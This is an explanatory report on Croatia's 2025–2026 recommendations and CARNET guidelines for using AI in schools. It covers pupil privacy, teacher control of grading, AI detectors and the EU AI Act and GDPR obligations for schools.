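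Asking the same pupils the same questions over time helps show which change came first. If a pupil starts using a chatbot every day in one year and becomes more anxious the next, while classmates whose habits stayed the same do not, that gives some support to the explanation that AI contributes to anxiety. If the anxiety came first, it becomes more plausible that anxiety leads pupils to use AI. Comparing pupils' answers with their own earlier ones also removes the effect of anything about them that stays constant, such as temperament or, in most cases, family background.

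This works only if the researchers question the same pupils each time. A new sample every year would show national trends but not how individual pupils change. Keeping the same pupils is difficult in Croatia because they change schools after the eighth grade. A pupil in grade 7 in 2025/26 will be in the first year of secondary school in 2027/28, possibly in another town. Pupils who drop out of a study like this tend to differ from those who stay, which skews the results.

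Even if everyone stays in the study, other things that change at the same time as AI use, such as the approach of final exams, can still be mistaken for effects of AI. Almost all older pupils will use AI, so the study will compare heavy users with light ones. "Using AI almost daily" may also mean something different in 2028 than it did in 2025. Researchers could learn a good deal about habits and well-being from the study, but experiments that assign pupils to work with or without AI are better suited to measuring its effect on learning.

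### The recommendations and their authors

The research team began drafting the recommendations without waiting for the main study. In July 2025 the team spent three days with experts from CARNET reviewing the data and writing a first version, according to the Catholic University of Croatia's *Research Workshop on Children and Youth Well-being* (2025). The finished document, *Preporuke za primjenu digitalnih tehnologija u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih*, by Merkaš, Ciboci Perša and colleagues, is dated February 2026, and CARNET and the university released it on 13 March. It has 14 authors, eight from the university and six from CARNET.

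None of the authors represents a school, but people from the schools saw the text before publication. The authors thank the pupils, parents, teachers, professional associates, principals and school coordinators for taking part in the revision and for their feedback, but don't record what these readers changed. Asking them was still worthwhile, since a teacher will notice sooner than a psychologist when advice can't work in a class of 25 pupils.

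The recommendations are separate from the guidelines that CARNET announced on 22 April 2026. They cover digital technology and well-being, including cyberbullying and screen time, with separate parts for pupils, parents, teachers, professional associates, principals and policymakers. The April guidelines are about AI in teaching. The government's note lists the two as separate achievements. The Catholic University of Croatia's *Participation of HKS researchers at the CUC 2026 conference* (2026) also lists them separately, describing presentations of the survey results and of the guidelines at the same event in mid-April. The two are easy to confuse because the same organisations worked on both within a few months, and because CARNET's entry on the EU platform calls the recommendations "national guidelines". This confusion might explain why Cedefop dates the guidelines to February, the month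 printed on the recommendations.

The recommendations are only loosely tied to the survey. The survey showed that people wanted rules, training and better equipment, and the recommendations address those requests. But the warnings about personal data and false answers from AI would be just as sound without the 3,913 questionnaires. No one tested whether schools that follow the advice do better than schools that don't.

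### Personal data

In its part for teachers, BrAIn's *Kako primjenjivati digitalnu tehnologiju u obrazovanju za dobrobit djece i mladih* advises against entering personal or sensitive information about themselves or their pupils into chatbots. The wording is "not recommended", which is softer than a ban. The part for professional associates repeats the advice and extends it to information about anyone else. The advice matters most for these associates, because a school psychologist's notes contain some of the most sensitive information in a school.

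Deleting a student's name is often not enough to hide who they are. A teacher might ask a chatbot how to help "a girl in grade 6 with dyslexia whose parents have just separated". In a village school with one sixth-grade class, many of the staff could identify her. A general question about supporting sixth-graders with dyslexia would be nearly as useful and would reveal nothing about her.

The teachers' part also lists marking and writing feedback among the tasks AI tools can help with. But pupils' essays often mention their families, illnesses and opinions, so a teacher who follows the privacy advice can paste in very few of them, at least into an ordinary chatbot. The text doesn't address this conflict, though it advises teachers to check which tools were developed for use with children and suit their subject.

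Under the recommendations, teachers should pass the same message on to pupils and remind them that whatever they do online can stay on record. Some pupils will find this advice hard to follow. EU Kids Online found that 14% of the Croatian children had talked to AI about their worries in the past month, which is almost impossible to do without typing in something personal. In its interviews with teenagers in 15 other countries, most used free versions of these tools, which limited how far they could protect their data. Telling such pupils not to share personal information is hardly enough. Professional associates are better placed to help them, because the recommendations also ask these staff to talk with pupils about how they feel when they use technology.

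The main data advice for parents concerns e-Dnevnik. Teachers should remind parents to log in through e-Citizens with their own credentials, never with the child's electronic identity. They should also encourage parents to let children report a grade themselves before looking it up, because this builds independence and gets families talking. The same reasoning could apply to the 87% of parents who want insight into conversations with AI, but the part for teachers doesn't extend it to them.

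### Checking and declaring

Chatbots can produce false information, so teachers should check chatbot output against reliable sources and teach pupils to do the same. A history teacher who has a chatbot write a quiz, for example, should look up every date before the class sees it. This is worth doing even though it uses up some of the time the chatbot saved.

The recommendations favour talking with pupils about AI over warning them. Teachers should find out which tools their pupils use and for what, try them out together, and help pupils judge how well each one does a particular school task. This is probably the best advice in the document, because a class that has watched a chatbot make up a poem and attribute it to a local author will remember that longer than a written rule. The teachers' part lacks examples for individual subjects, which teachers told the researchers they needed.

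Pupils who have used AI for a school task should tell the teacher and state it in the work itself. Teachers have the same duty for materials they made with AI, which is fair and gives pupils an example to follow. The recommendations don't prescribe a form. "I used AI" would satisfy the wording but tell the teacher almost nothing. A more useful note might read: "I asked a chatbot to explain inflation and to suggest a structure. I wrote the text and found the figures myself."

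Pupils will quickly stop declaring their use of AI if those who admit to using a chatbot get lower marks than those who hide it. The teachers' part tells pupils that AI can assist them but can't replace their own work, effort and creativity. It doesn't say where assistance ends or what should happen to a pupil who goes beyond it, so schools have to decide both.

### School rules, equipment and well-being

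Both parts recommend that staff push for school rules on AI and involve the people who will have to follow them. Teachers should propose that everyone affected takes part, and professional associates should bring principals, teachers and pupils together to write and revise the rules. The rules should cover staff as well as pupils. Schools also need a protocol for responding when a pupil has been bullied online or exposed to other digital risks, and staff should ask for one if their school has none. Pupils should know that they can report cyberbullying directly to the professional associate.

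The teachers' part assumes that most schools already have some rules on digital technology and AI tools and that teachers know them. This seems inconsistent with a study in which teachers asked for clear guidelines. Perhaps many schools have rules about phones but few have rules about chatbots. Letting each school write its own rules has the advantage that a small primary school and a large gymnasium can have different ones, but two pupils in the same town can then face opposite rules for the same homework.

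Principals are involved mainly because their approval is needed. Under the recommendations, teachers should tell the school clearly which tools they need, and professional associates should link teachers with the principal on equipment and training. Principals also decide which channels a school uses to communicate with families. The recommended channels are official ones, such as CARNET's Informativka platform. Merkaš wants schools to have such channels and shared expectations so that parents don't hear different things from the mathematics teacher and the class teacher.

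Parents should set limits on technology at home. Professional associates should explain to them why family rules matter and what risks AI brings, for example in a short workshop at a parents' meeting. Much of the remaining advice is about using technology in a balanced way. Class teachers can devote a lesson to how pupils feel during and after using technology and have them plan their daily use. Professional associates should encourage exercise and screen-free hobbies such as reading, painting and board games. Staff should also watch their own technology habits, partly because pupils copy them.

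None of this works well without support from policymakers. Merkaš and colleagues concede in their introduction that privacy and other problems with AI call for measures beyond what individuals can decide. In her June 2026 slides, Merkaš goes further, calling infrastructure an "ethical condition", meaning that devices, internet, technical support and licences determine what responsible use is possible in practice. She is right. A teacher whose school has no licence for a trustworthy tool will either go without or open a free chatbot on a private account, where advice on personal data is hardest to follow. Policymakers are responsible for this part of the problem because they control the money.

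## What the April 2026 guidelines say

Teachers in the 2025 survey had asked for clear guidelines on AI. CARNET published its guidelines less than six weeks after the recommendations on well-being. The guidelines cover when AI is appropriate in teaching, which the recommendations had mostly left open. Cedefop's English summary, dated 5 August 2026, gives the substance of the guidelines but not their exact wording, which would matter in some of the harder cases.

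### Authors and date

CARNET's announcement names no individual authors. Their sources were the pilot research from 2024/25 and existing European and international policies on AI.

Researchers from the Catholic University of Croatia, one of the two outside contributors, ran the pilot research. The university is also a BrAIn partner for six years, so it can supply new findings for later versions. The other contributor was the Commission for the Ethical Application of Digital Technologies. Its name suggests that it advised on ethics, but CARNET doesn't describe what it did. Teachers are the main readers, but the announcement doesn't mention any among the collaborators. They contributed mainly through the survey and the focus groups.

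CARNET and the government give April as the publication date, while Cedefop gives February. April is more reliable because CARNET and the government should know when the guidelines came out. Cedefop's article dates from August and also covers the survey, which makes it more likely that Cedefop confused the survey with the recommendations.

### The benefits and the risks

The guidelines recognise four benefits of AI in schools. AI can adapt learning to each pupil, take over some of teachers' administrative work, track pupils' progress and warn early when one falls behind, and make lessons accessible to pupils who would otherwise struggle to take part.

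CARNET is building tools within BrAIn for two of the four benefits, personalised learning and early warnings. Both are also among the possible future priorities at the end of the guidelines, which include expanding personalised learning and integrating smart recommendation systems. The benefits may still be real, but teachers should know that the organisation advising them on AI tools is also developing some, especially when they read about early warnings, where the risks are greatest.

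Cedefop lists five groups of risks:

- AI systems that reach decisions in ways nobody can follow
- threats to privacy from large-scale data collection
- biased or unfair results
- cheating with generative AI
- harm to pupils' well-being and learning, including overreliance on technology and weaker critical thinking

An early-warning system can run into the first three at once. Suppose a system flags a girl in grade 7 as likely to fail mathematics, and her parents ask why. If the model has combined her grades, absences and hundreds of exercise results into a single score, her class teacher may be unable to tell them. The system also needs years of records on every pupil, including the majority who were never at risk of failing. And if pupils from distant villages used to miss more lessons and get lower grades, the model may flag a girl from such a village who is doing well.

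Teachers can't easily prove that a pupil has cheated with AI. Glas Slavonije's *Može li profesor otkriti da je seminarski rad napisao AI?* (December 2026) reported experts' warnings that software claiming to detect AI-written text is not reliable proof of cheating. The article is about Croatian universities, but the same problem arises in schools. If a chatbot wrote 20 of 100 essays, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 16 chatbot essays and 4 honest ones, so one in five accused pupils would be innocent. The experts preferred education and different ways of testing knowledge to bans.

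The last group of risks is the hardest to notice in time. A pupil who relies too much on a chatbot usually hands in better homework than before, so the first sign of trouble may be a bad result on an in-class test.

Cedefop's list does not include false answers. They may come under another heading in the Croatian text, and the general principle that use of AI must remain "critical, supervised and ethically guided" implies that somebody checks the output. The BrAIn recommendations address false answers more directly. A teacher who reads only the guidelines could worry more about bias than about a wrong date on a worksheet, although the wrong date is far more likely to come up in everyday teaching.

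### When AI adds educational value

The central principle is that schools should use AI only where it clearly adds educational value. By default, then, a teacher would teach fractions without a chatbot, and would need a reason to use one.

To apply the test, a teacher has to know what pupils are supposed to learn and compare the lesson with AI to the same lesson without it. In a class that is learning to write arguments, pupils who draft their own essays and then ask a chatbot for the strongest objections get feedback that a teacher with 25 pupils can't give each of them. But if the chatbot writes the first draft, it does the part they were meant to practise. Both cases involve the same tool, pupils and topic, so a list of approved tools couldn't replace the test.

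In its note to the Council of the EU, the government similarly distinguishes "pedagogically guided use" from "unregulated automation". The first presumably means that a teacher has chosen the purpose and watches the result. An example of the second would be a platform that picks exercises, marks them and moves pupils on to the next topic without a teacher checking its work. Many real cases fall in between. A teacher who sets up such a platform carefully in September but has stopped checking it by November has moved from guided use to unregulated automation, even if the settings are the same.

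Cedefop names four kinds of use that can pass the test. The first is lesson planning and differentiated instruction, which means giving pupils in one class tasks of different difficulty. It carries little risk because the teacher sees everything before the pupils do, and it helps because few teachers have time to write three versions of every worksheet. But the test is looser than it sounds, because a chatbot that drafts a lesson plan mostly saves the teacher work. Pupils benefit only if the plan is better than the old one or the teacher spends the saved time on them.

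AI can also support projects, research and creative work. A group of students studying their town's water supply could ask a chatbot for questions to put to the local waterworks, then conduct the interview themselves. This use needs the most supervision, because projects run for weeks, much of the work happens at home, and a chatbot can do nearly all of it.

AI tools are better suited to feedback and practice in basic skills. A pupil who mixes up *č* and *ć* can do thirty short exercises and find out at once which answers were wrong. Spelling and arithmetic have right answers, so the tool's mistakes are rarer and easier to spot than in comments on an essay.

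AI feedback on longer writing is less certain to help. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) analysed 2,988 cases in which 283 Estonian university students received AI feedback on reflective essays and then judged it. The students found it helpful 57% of the time, and their reactions grew less positive over the semester. Finding the feedback helpful was not associated with deeper reflection in later essays. Younger pupils might respond differently from these first-year humanities students, but the study is a good reason not to treat pupils' satisfaction with a tool as evidence of its educational value.

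The fourth kind is assistive technology, such as software that turns speech into text. A pupil with severe writing difficulties who might write only three lines in answer to a history question can show what he knows by dictating. In a spelling test, the same software would do the spelling that the teacher wants to measure, so whether even this least controversial use is appropriate depends on the task.

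The test's main weakness is that it gives no standard for judging whether a tool "clearly" adds value. The teacher who wants to use the tool normally makes that judgment, and an enthusiastic teacher is likely to find value in most uses. Teachers of the same subject could easily apply the test better by comparing notes after a term and dropping the uses that hadn't helped. Cedefop's summary neither requires nor prevents this.

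### The teacher decides the grade

The guidelines are firmest on assessment. AI may help teachers by generating tests, giving feedback and supplying learning analytics, but the teacher must control the final evaluation. Cedefop's reasons are fairness, accountability and the bias that can result from automating grading too far.

The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) provides some evidence for the worry about fairness. Researchers led by the university had three leading AI systems, in their latest versions as of April 2026, grade more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems matched the degree class given by human markers only about half the time. Human markers also disagree with one another, so the pattern of the errors is more worrying than their number. The systems often misjudged the best and worst essays and tended to reward style over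 substance. In Croatian schools, where grades run from 1 (fail) to 5, a tool with the same habits would give too many 3s and 4s, underrating original but clumsy essays and passing smooth but empty ones. Newer models may do better, and school essays are simpler than university ones, but that may not solve the problem.

Accountability matters because grades affect admission to secondary school, so a pupil or parent may ask why an essay got a 3. A teacher who has read the essay can point to a specific weakness, such as a missing argument in the second half. Without reading it, the teacher can at best repeat the program's explanation, which may have been generated after the mark and may not reflect how the mark was produced.

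Human teachers are biased too, and a program could in some cases be fairer than a tired teacher, but bias in a widely used program would affect more pupils. A teacher who marks down dialect words affects only their own classes. If hundreds of schools used a grading model that did the same, pupils from Zagorje or the islands would lose marks in all of them, and changing schools wouldn't help.

Teachers elsewhere have arrived at much the same rule on their own. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on work with 19 school teachers who tried out an AI grading platform. The teachers valued its quick written comments for helping pupils improve, but they distrusted its scores and wanted a person to oversee them.

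Pupils seem to prefer a division of labour very close to the one in the guidelines. In autumn 2026 AISE, the essay-assessment project in which CARNET is a partner, surveyed 170 pupils in four countries, 82 of them in Croatia. Bug.hr's *Treba li AI ocjenjivati eseje?* reports that 52% wanted the teacher and AI to assess their essays together. Quick feedback would help them write better, according to 63%, but only 27% trusted AI feedback as much as a teacher's, and 55% feared that the AI wouldn't understand what they were trying to say. More pupils wanted the platform to show them tips for improvement (74%) than a grade (44%). The sample is small and comes from the project's partner schools.

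### When control is only formal

A teacher who accepts every mark that a program suggests is a hard case. The program is then doing the grading in practice, although the teacher formally decides, since nothing enters e-Dnevnik without a click.

This can happen even to conscientious people, because they pay less attention to a suggestion after twenty others have looked reasonable. A teacher who already knows that the program gave an essay a 4 will also tend to notice the things that deserve a 4. Universities in the UK face the same difficulty. Ten of them have been trialling Graide, a platform that uses a marking scheme and sample essays to produce feedback and marks. Academics confirm these before students see them. Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial 'not looking to replace humans'* (2026) reports that the organisers insist they don't want to replace academics. But how much of the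 academic's role remains depends on how long they spend confirming each mark.

A teacher who has gone a whole term without changing any of the program's marks has almost certainly stopped judging the essays. Suppose that a program and a teacher, grading independently, would agree on 90% of essays, which is generous. The chance of their agreeing on all 25 essays in a class is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Over four such classes it is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. At the 50% agreement in the Cambridge study, the chance of a perfect match in just one class would be about 1 in 33 million. A principal could identify such teachers from the program's records, if it keeps them, without reading any essays.

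A teacher can change a few of the program's suggested marks and still rely heavily on the rest. A better safeguard is to read the essay and decide on a provisional grade before looking at the suggestion. Asking the program only for comments, without a mark, is better still. Both safeguards reduce the time the program saves, which is probably why people will be tempted to skip them.

Other cases are less clear. CARNET is probably not worried about software that scores a multiple-choice test, provided that the teacher has checked the questions and the answer key and decides how many points earn which grade, because the software then only counts points. Learning analytics are trickier. If a pupil is between a 3 and a 4 at the end of the year and a dashboard predicts that she will do badly next year, giving her a 3 because of the prediction would punish her for what other pupils with similar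 records did. The teacher would still formally be in control, but a grade is supposed to reflect what the pupil has shown, so the prediction should have no weight.

### What each group has to do

Under the guidelines, teachers' main task is to be competent with AI. Cedefop calls this a key condition for using AI meaningfully, and the rest of the guidelines depend on it, since a teacher who doesn't know how chatbots fail can't supervise their use. Teachers need time and training to become competent, but the guidelines list continuous professional development only as a possible future priority.

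The guidelines say pupils should learn to use AI responsibly, transparently and ethically. Since few pupils take the BrAIn course, most will have to learn this in ordinary lessons. Transparency is the most concrete of the three, because teachers can ask pupils to note what they used a chatbot for. It is much harder to say what ethical use requires of a twelve-year-old.

Principals and other school leaders have to ensure that AI use is safe, equitable and lawful. Equity is easy to overlook. If a teacher sets a project that goes better with a paid chatbot, pupils whose parents pay for a subscription have an advantage. The principal can obtain a tool that everyone can use at school, or ask the teacher to design the task so the free version is enough. Lawfulness is harder to ensure, at least for the head of a small rural school with no lawyer to ask.

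Parents should receive guidance so that they can understand what the school does and take part in an informed way. They are the only group with no task beyond being informed, and Cedefop's summary doesn't specify who should inform them. Class teachers will probably do this at parents' meetings. Most parents in the survey wanted insight into their children's use of AI, so schools should expect questions too difficult to answer in a leaflet.

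Finally, the guidelines call on policymakers to provide a suitable regulatory framework and safeguards for personal data. CARNET, which answers to the ministry, can't make them do it. Principals have to ensure lawful use now, even though policymakers have yet to provide part of the framework that would explain how.

The recommendations have a part for professional associates, but Cedefop's summary doesn't list them as a separate group. This is a pity, because a school psychologist or special-needs specialist often knows better than the subject teacher which pupil would benefit from speech-to-text software.

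### What "living document" commits CARNET to

CARNET promises to update the guidelines regularly as technology and knowledge develop. Updates are necessary because guidance on chatbots that answer questions becomes outdated once pupils can have an AI agent log in to the school's learning platform and complete the exercises. ChatGPT, for example, made the European Commission's ethical guidelines for teachers outdated almost immediately.

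The guidelines are to be updated regularly, but the announcement doesn't specify how often, who is responsible for revisions, or how teachers can propose changes. BrAIn ends in 2029, after which updates will need another source of money or staff time.

Frequent updates are also hard for schools to follow. A school that bases its own rules on the April text will want to know when a later version contradicts them, and teachers can't reread the whole document every few months to find out. A dated list of changes would solve most of this problem. CARNET could also keep the principles stable and move whatever depends on particular tools into an appendix. CroAI, CARNET's partner in BrAIn, did something similar with a free handbook for teachers in November 2026. According to Bug.hr's *Praktični vodič za nastavnike*, the book comes with a public online repository that includes a regularly updated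 overview of current tools.

### An example: a quiz at three levels and 25 essays

A geography teacher with 25 pupils in grade 7 might want a quiz on the Croatian coast at three levels of difficulty, and help with comments on essays about whether the islands should limit the number of tourists.

She first decides whether to use a chatbot. That is easy for the quiz, because Cedefop explicitly lists differentiated instruction as a use. Under the guidelines, she also decides whether this class needs three levels. If the pupils are all at about the same stage, one good quiz will serve them better than three mediocre ones.

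Next she writes the prompt, which doesn't have to mention any pupils. She can ask for one version that tests recall, one that asks for explanations and one that has pupils apply what they know to an unfamiliar map. This fits the guidelines' emphasis on privacy, and it will probably also produce a better quiz because the prompt explains what the levels mean. CroAI's handbook, by Karlo Knežević, has recipes for such tasks, including a worksheet at three levels, a quiz with a marking scheme and feedback on essays. It also explains which data a teacher should never enter.

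Then she has to check the result, since the guidelines require continuous human oversight. Perhaps the easiest version asks for the largest Croatian island and gives Krk as the answer. Krk and Cres are almost the same size, and sources disagree about which is larger, so a pupil who writes "Cres" would lose a point unfairly. She deletes the question. She should also compare the three versions. If the easy one only asks for names while the hard one covers how karst landscapes form, pupils with the easy version will miss the main idea of the unit.

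The teacher can assign the versions or let pupils choose. A pupil who is assigned a level may be kept at it for years, but if pupils choose, able but lazy ones may take the easy version. If the quiz is only for practice, software can score it and show the results immediately. If it counts towards the grade, she can ask the chatbot for advice, but she has to decide herself what the points are worth and whether a perfect score on the easiest version can earn a 5.

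The essays are more difficult because they contain personal details, although the guidelines allow AI to provide feedback. One pupil writes that his parents rent out two apartments on Vis and that his grandmother can't sleep in August because of the noise. Even without his name, this is the kind of information that BrAIn's separate recommendations advise teachers to keep out of chatbots. If the school has approved a tool for pupils' work, she can use that, and the principal must make sure the arrangement is lawful. If it hasn't, she can read the essays herself, note that eleven pupils gave opinions without reasons, and ask the chatbot for a short exercise on supporting a claim with evidence, without pasting in any of the pupils' writing.

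Suppose the school does have an approved tool. The teacher asks it for two strengths and one suggestion per essay, and no grade. She has to check each comment against the essay, because a chatbot can easily praise a "clear structure" that isn't there or miss that a pupil has misunderstood the question. She rewrites some comments and deletes others. Telling the class that she used AI for the first draft of the comments would be in the spirit of the guidelines, under which pupils should be open about their own use.

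This saves her less time than she may have hoped. Suppose she takes eight minutes to read each essay and seven to write comments, so the whole class takes a little over six hours. If she instead checks and corrects the chatbot's comments in three minutes per essay, she saves 100 minutes. Skipping the reading would save another 200, but she can't do that without giving up control of the grade.

The teacher decides the grades herself, ideally before she opens the comments, and enters them in e-Dnevnik. If a parent later asks about a grade, she can explain it by referring to the essay.

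One essay bothers the teacher because it is fluent, contains no mistakes and sounds nothing like the girl who handed it in. An AI detector's result wouldn't be proof, so it makes sense to ask the girl to explain her argument and how she wrote the essay. If she can, the teacher should grade it like any other, even if some doubt remains. If she can't, the teacher needs a school rule that sets out what happens next, and many schools may not have one yet. Next time, the teacher could have pupils write the first paragraph in class or base the essay on interviews with their neighbours, which a chatbot can't conduct but could still invent.

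## The legal force of the guidelines and the European law behind them

The guidelines appear to be advice, although a May 2026 note from the Croatian government to the other member states in the Council of the EU called them the country's "first official regulatory instrument" for AI in classrooms, which suggests that schools must obey them. The binding rules come mostly from two EU laws, the AI Act and the GDPR. The EU amended the AI Act three months after CARNET published the guidelines.

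### "First official regulatory instrument"

The guidelines can fairly be called official, since a public body wrote them with public money and the government presented them abroad. Whether they are the first is harder to judge, because the European Commission's booklet had been available in Croatian since 2022 and the 2024 handbook by Kralj and colleagues came from an association. The claim holds if "first" means the first national text with official backing, unless the similarly named document in the OECD's database was also official.

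The word "regulatory" probably overstates the guidelines' legal force. Croatian schools must follow acts of parliament and the ordinances (*pravilnici*) that the minister issues under them, such as the one on assessing pupils. CARNET can set conditions for using its own services, but it can't issue an ordinance or tell a teacher how to grade. The ministry could have given the guidelines legal force by adopting them in an ordinance, but neither CARNET's announcement nor the government's note mentions this. The note was written to advertise the project, so it would very likely have included such a step.

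CARNET describes the text as a "framework" with "concrete recommendations". According to Cedefop, the guidelines also call on policymakers to provide an appropriate regulatory framework, which suggests that the guidelines are not one themselves.

A school that ignores the guidelines therefore faces no known penalty for that alone. A school can make them binding on itself by writing them into its house rules, which the school board adopts. The guidelines could also matter if a parent complains about a grade that a program produced, because the school would find it awkward to explain why it disregarded public advice to keep the teacher in control.

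No document can ensure that schools comply with the GDPR and the AI Act, although the government's note says the guidelines do. A school could follow every recommendation and still break the law by letting pupils use a chatbot without a proper contract with its provider.

### The four high-risk uses

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in Croatia without having to be written into national law. Member states run their own education systems, but this does not affect how the Act classifies AI tools, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published on 19 May.

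The Act distinguishes between the "provider", which develops a system or puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it in its work. A school is normally a deployer. *Etički i pravni vodič* (Bertel, Putz and colleagues, 2025), the summary of the EducationalAI project's guide, warns that an institution counts as a provider and has more duties if it develops a system further.

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Four are in education:

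- deciding who gets into a school or programme, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education someone should receive or can enter
- monitoring pupils and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The second will affect ordinary teachers most. The European Commission interprets it as covering only summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, and not formative assessment, which is meant to help a pupil improve. A program that comments on a practice essay is therefore not high-risk, but one that proposes a mark is high-risk if the mark counts towards the final grade. Marks in e-Dnevnik do count, so most programs that suggest marks to Croatian teachers would be high-risk.

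Under the same draft, tutoring systems and learning analytics that only support teaching are not high-risk. This helps BrAIn, but such tools can easily become high-risk. One of the draft's examples is a learning assistant that gives pupils feedback and writes a report with grades after each unit. It is high-risk because teachers also use the reports when they decide final grades. The Commission's revised guidelines for educators, as summarised by Digital Watch, are more cautious and include progress tracking among the uses that may be high-risk. A school with an early-warning dashboard would be wise not to use its predictions to decide grades or class placement.

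The fourth use applies only to tests. It doesn't cover software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism after pupils have handed them in, and presumably it doesn't cover detectors of AI-written text either. This is strange, because an error by a detector can lead to an honest pupil being accused of cheating, just as an error by a webcam system can.

The draft isn't binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects national authorities to follow the Commission.

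### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) can exempt a system used in one of these four areas from the high-risk class if the system doesn't materially influence the decision. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, and the detection of patterns in past decisions.

The European Commission gives three examples on a web page about education. A program that averages a pupil's marks with fixed weights performs a narrow procedural task. One that checks a teacher's finished exam for ambiguous wording improves completed work, provided it doesn't change the exam's difficulty or core content. A tool performs a preparatory task if it suggests questions a teacher can use to judge whether a student is ready for a course.

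The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about them. Many AI systems used in education do this, such as tools that predict which applicants will drop out. A tool that sorts application documents into folders can be exempt.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A school considering such a tool can therefore ask for that documentation, which would be more informative than a salesperson's assurance that the product is "AI Act compliant".

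### Emotions, oversight and AI literacy

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers teachers as well as pupils. It applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so a program that infers gloom from an essay's wording isn't covered. EPALE, the EU's online platform for adult education, gives two examples of banned uses: assessing students' attention through emotion recognition, and detecting anxiety during an admission exam.

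CARNET's guidelines recommend continuous human oversight of every AI tool used in teaching, but they cannot require it. The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The provider must design such a system so that a person can understand its limits, reject its output and stop it. The school must then assign the oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

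The Act also requires overseers to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as a teacher does by confirming every suggested mark. Such oversight wouldn't change the system's class, because the Commission treats a program that only proposes grades as high-risk even though a teacher makes the decision.

The AI literacy duty applies to all deployers, including schools whose staff only use a chatbot for worksheets. Before July 2026, deployers had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under Article 4 as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

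This duty is much easier to meet. In a small school, sending teachers to a CARNET webinar and discussing it at a staff meeting would probably be enough, though the measures have to suit what staff already know and the people affected by the tools. The duty covers staff and others who use AI on the school's behalf, and it doesn't give pupils a right to lessons about AI.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

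The EU signed the amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Those duties now apply to education from 2 December 2027, because the four education uses are in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists education under that date. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts or medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

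| Date | What applies | What it means for a school |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans and the original literacy duty | No tools that infer emotions, outside the two exceptions |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus | A softer literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules | Chatbots have to identify themselves as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | "Nudification" apps are illegal |
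| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III | Rules for AI in admission, grading, placement and exam monitoring |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Grading tools bought earlier have to comply |

The last row matters because of a grace period. A high-risk system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. The grace period depends on when the provider first sold that type and model, so an essay grader launched in November 2027 could be sold to new schools for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include state schools, must comply by August 2030 at the latest. The grace period may often end sooner, since AI companies rarely leave a product unchanged for long.

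The delay makes CARNET's guidelines more useful. Until December 2027, the AI Act requires very little of a school that uses an automatic grader, and the guidelines partly fill that gap with non-binding advice that the teacher should control the final evaluation.

CARNET wrote that advice before the Omnibus. Any passage that gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties is now wrong, and any description of the literacy duty needs the softer wording. An updated version should include the grace period, the ban on sexual deepfakes, and the Commission's examples, which came out four weeks after the guidelines. When it covers the ban, it should explain that the Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI privately. A pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate at home may still be committing a crime under other laws.

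Other texts have this problem too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) came out in March, but the Commission had finished the manuscript in November 2025. The legal guide by Bertel and colleagues dates from the same month, although it gives few dates and is less outdated. Croatian press coverage is more current. *Akt o umjetnoj inteligenciji* (Fišić, 2026), an October article in the daily Jutarnji list, covers the bans, the labelling of AI content and mandatory AI literacy, but it is aimed at companies.

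### The GDPR when pupils use a chatbot

The Omnibus left the GDPR's duties for schools in place, and these apply now. A teacher might want her eighth-graders, who are 13 or 14, to question a chatbot about a novel. The provider receives almost no information about the pupils if she types the class's questions herself on the classroom screen, but if each pupil logs in, it receives their account details and whatever they type, which might include personal matters such as their parents' divorce.

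In the second case the school is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it needs a legal basis. Consent must be freely given, and a pupil can't easily refuse when the whole class is doing the exercise and the teacher gives the grades. A state school can more plausibly rely on its public task of educating children, but it must then show that using the data is necessary for that task. This is difficult if the class could discuss the novel just as well without accounts. The guidelines' test of whether AI clearly adds educational value is therefore a good starting point for the legal question too.

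If an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent, the child has to be old enough to give it. The GDPR sets the age at 16 and lets member states lower it to 13. Croatia kept 16 in its 2018 act implementing the GDPR. A parent has to consent for younger pupils, who include everyone in primary school and many in the first years of secondary school. The 2024 handbook's limit of 13 doesn't replace this rule. A school that chooses a legal basis other than consent still has to follow the chatbot provider's own age limits. BrAIn's Virtual Learning Assistant avoids some of these problems because it will be opt-in and require parental consent.

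Data minimisation means collecting and using only what the purpose requires. For the novel, pupils don't need to give their full names, and the teacher can tell them to ask about the characters without mentioning their own families. The law on health data is stricter than the softly worded advice in *Brain preporuke Za strucne suradnike* (2026), BrAIn's recommendations for professional associates. A psychologist who pastes notes on an identifiable pupil's depression into a free chatbot on a private account is almost certainly breaking the law.

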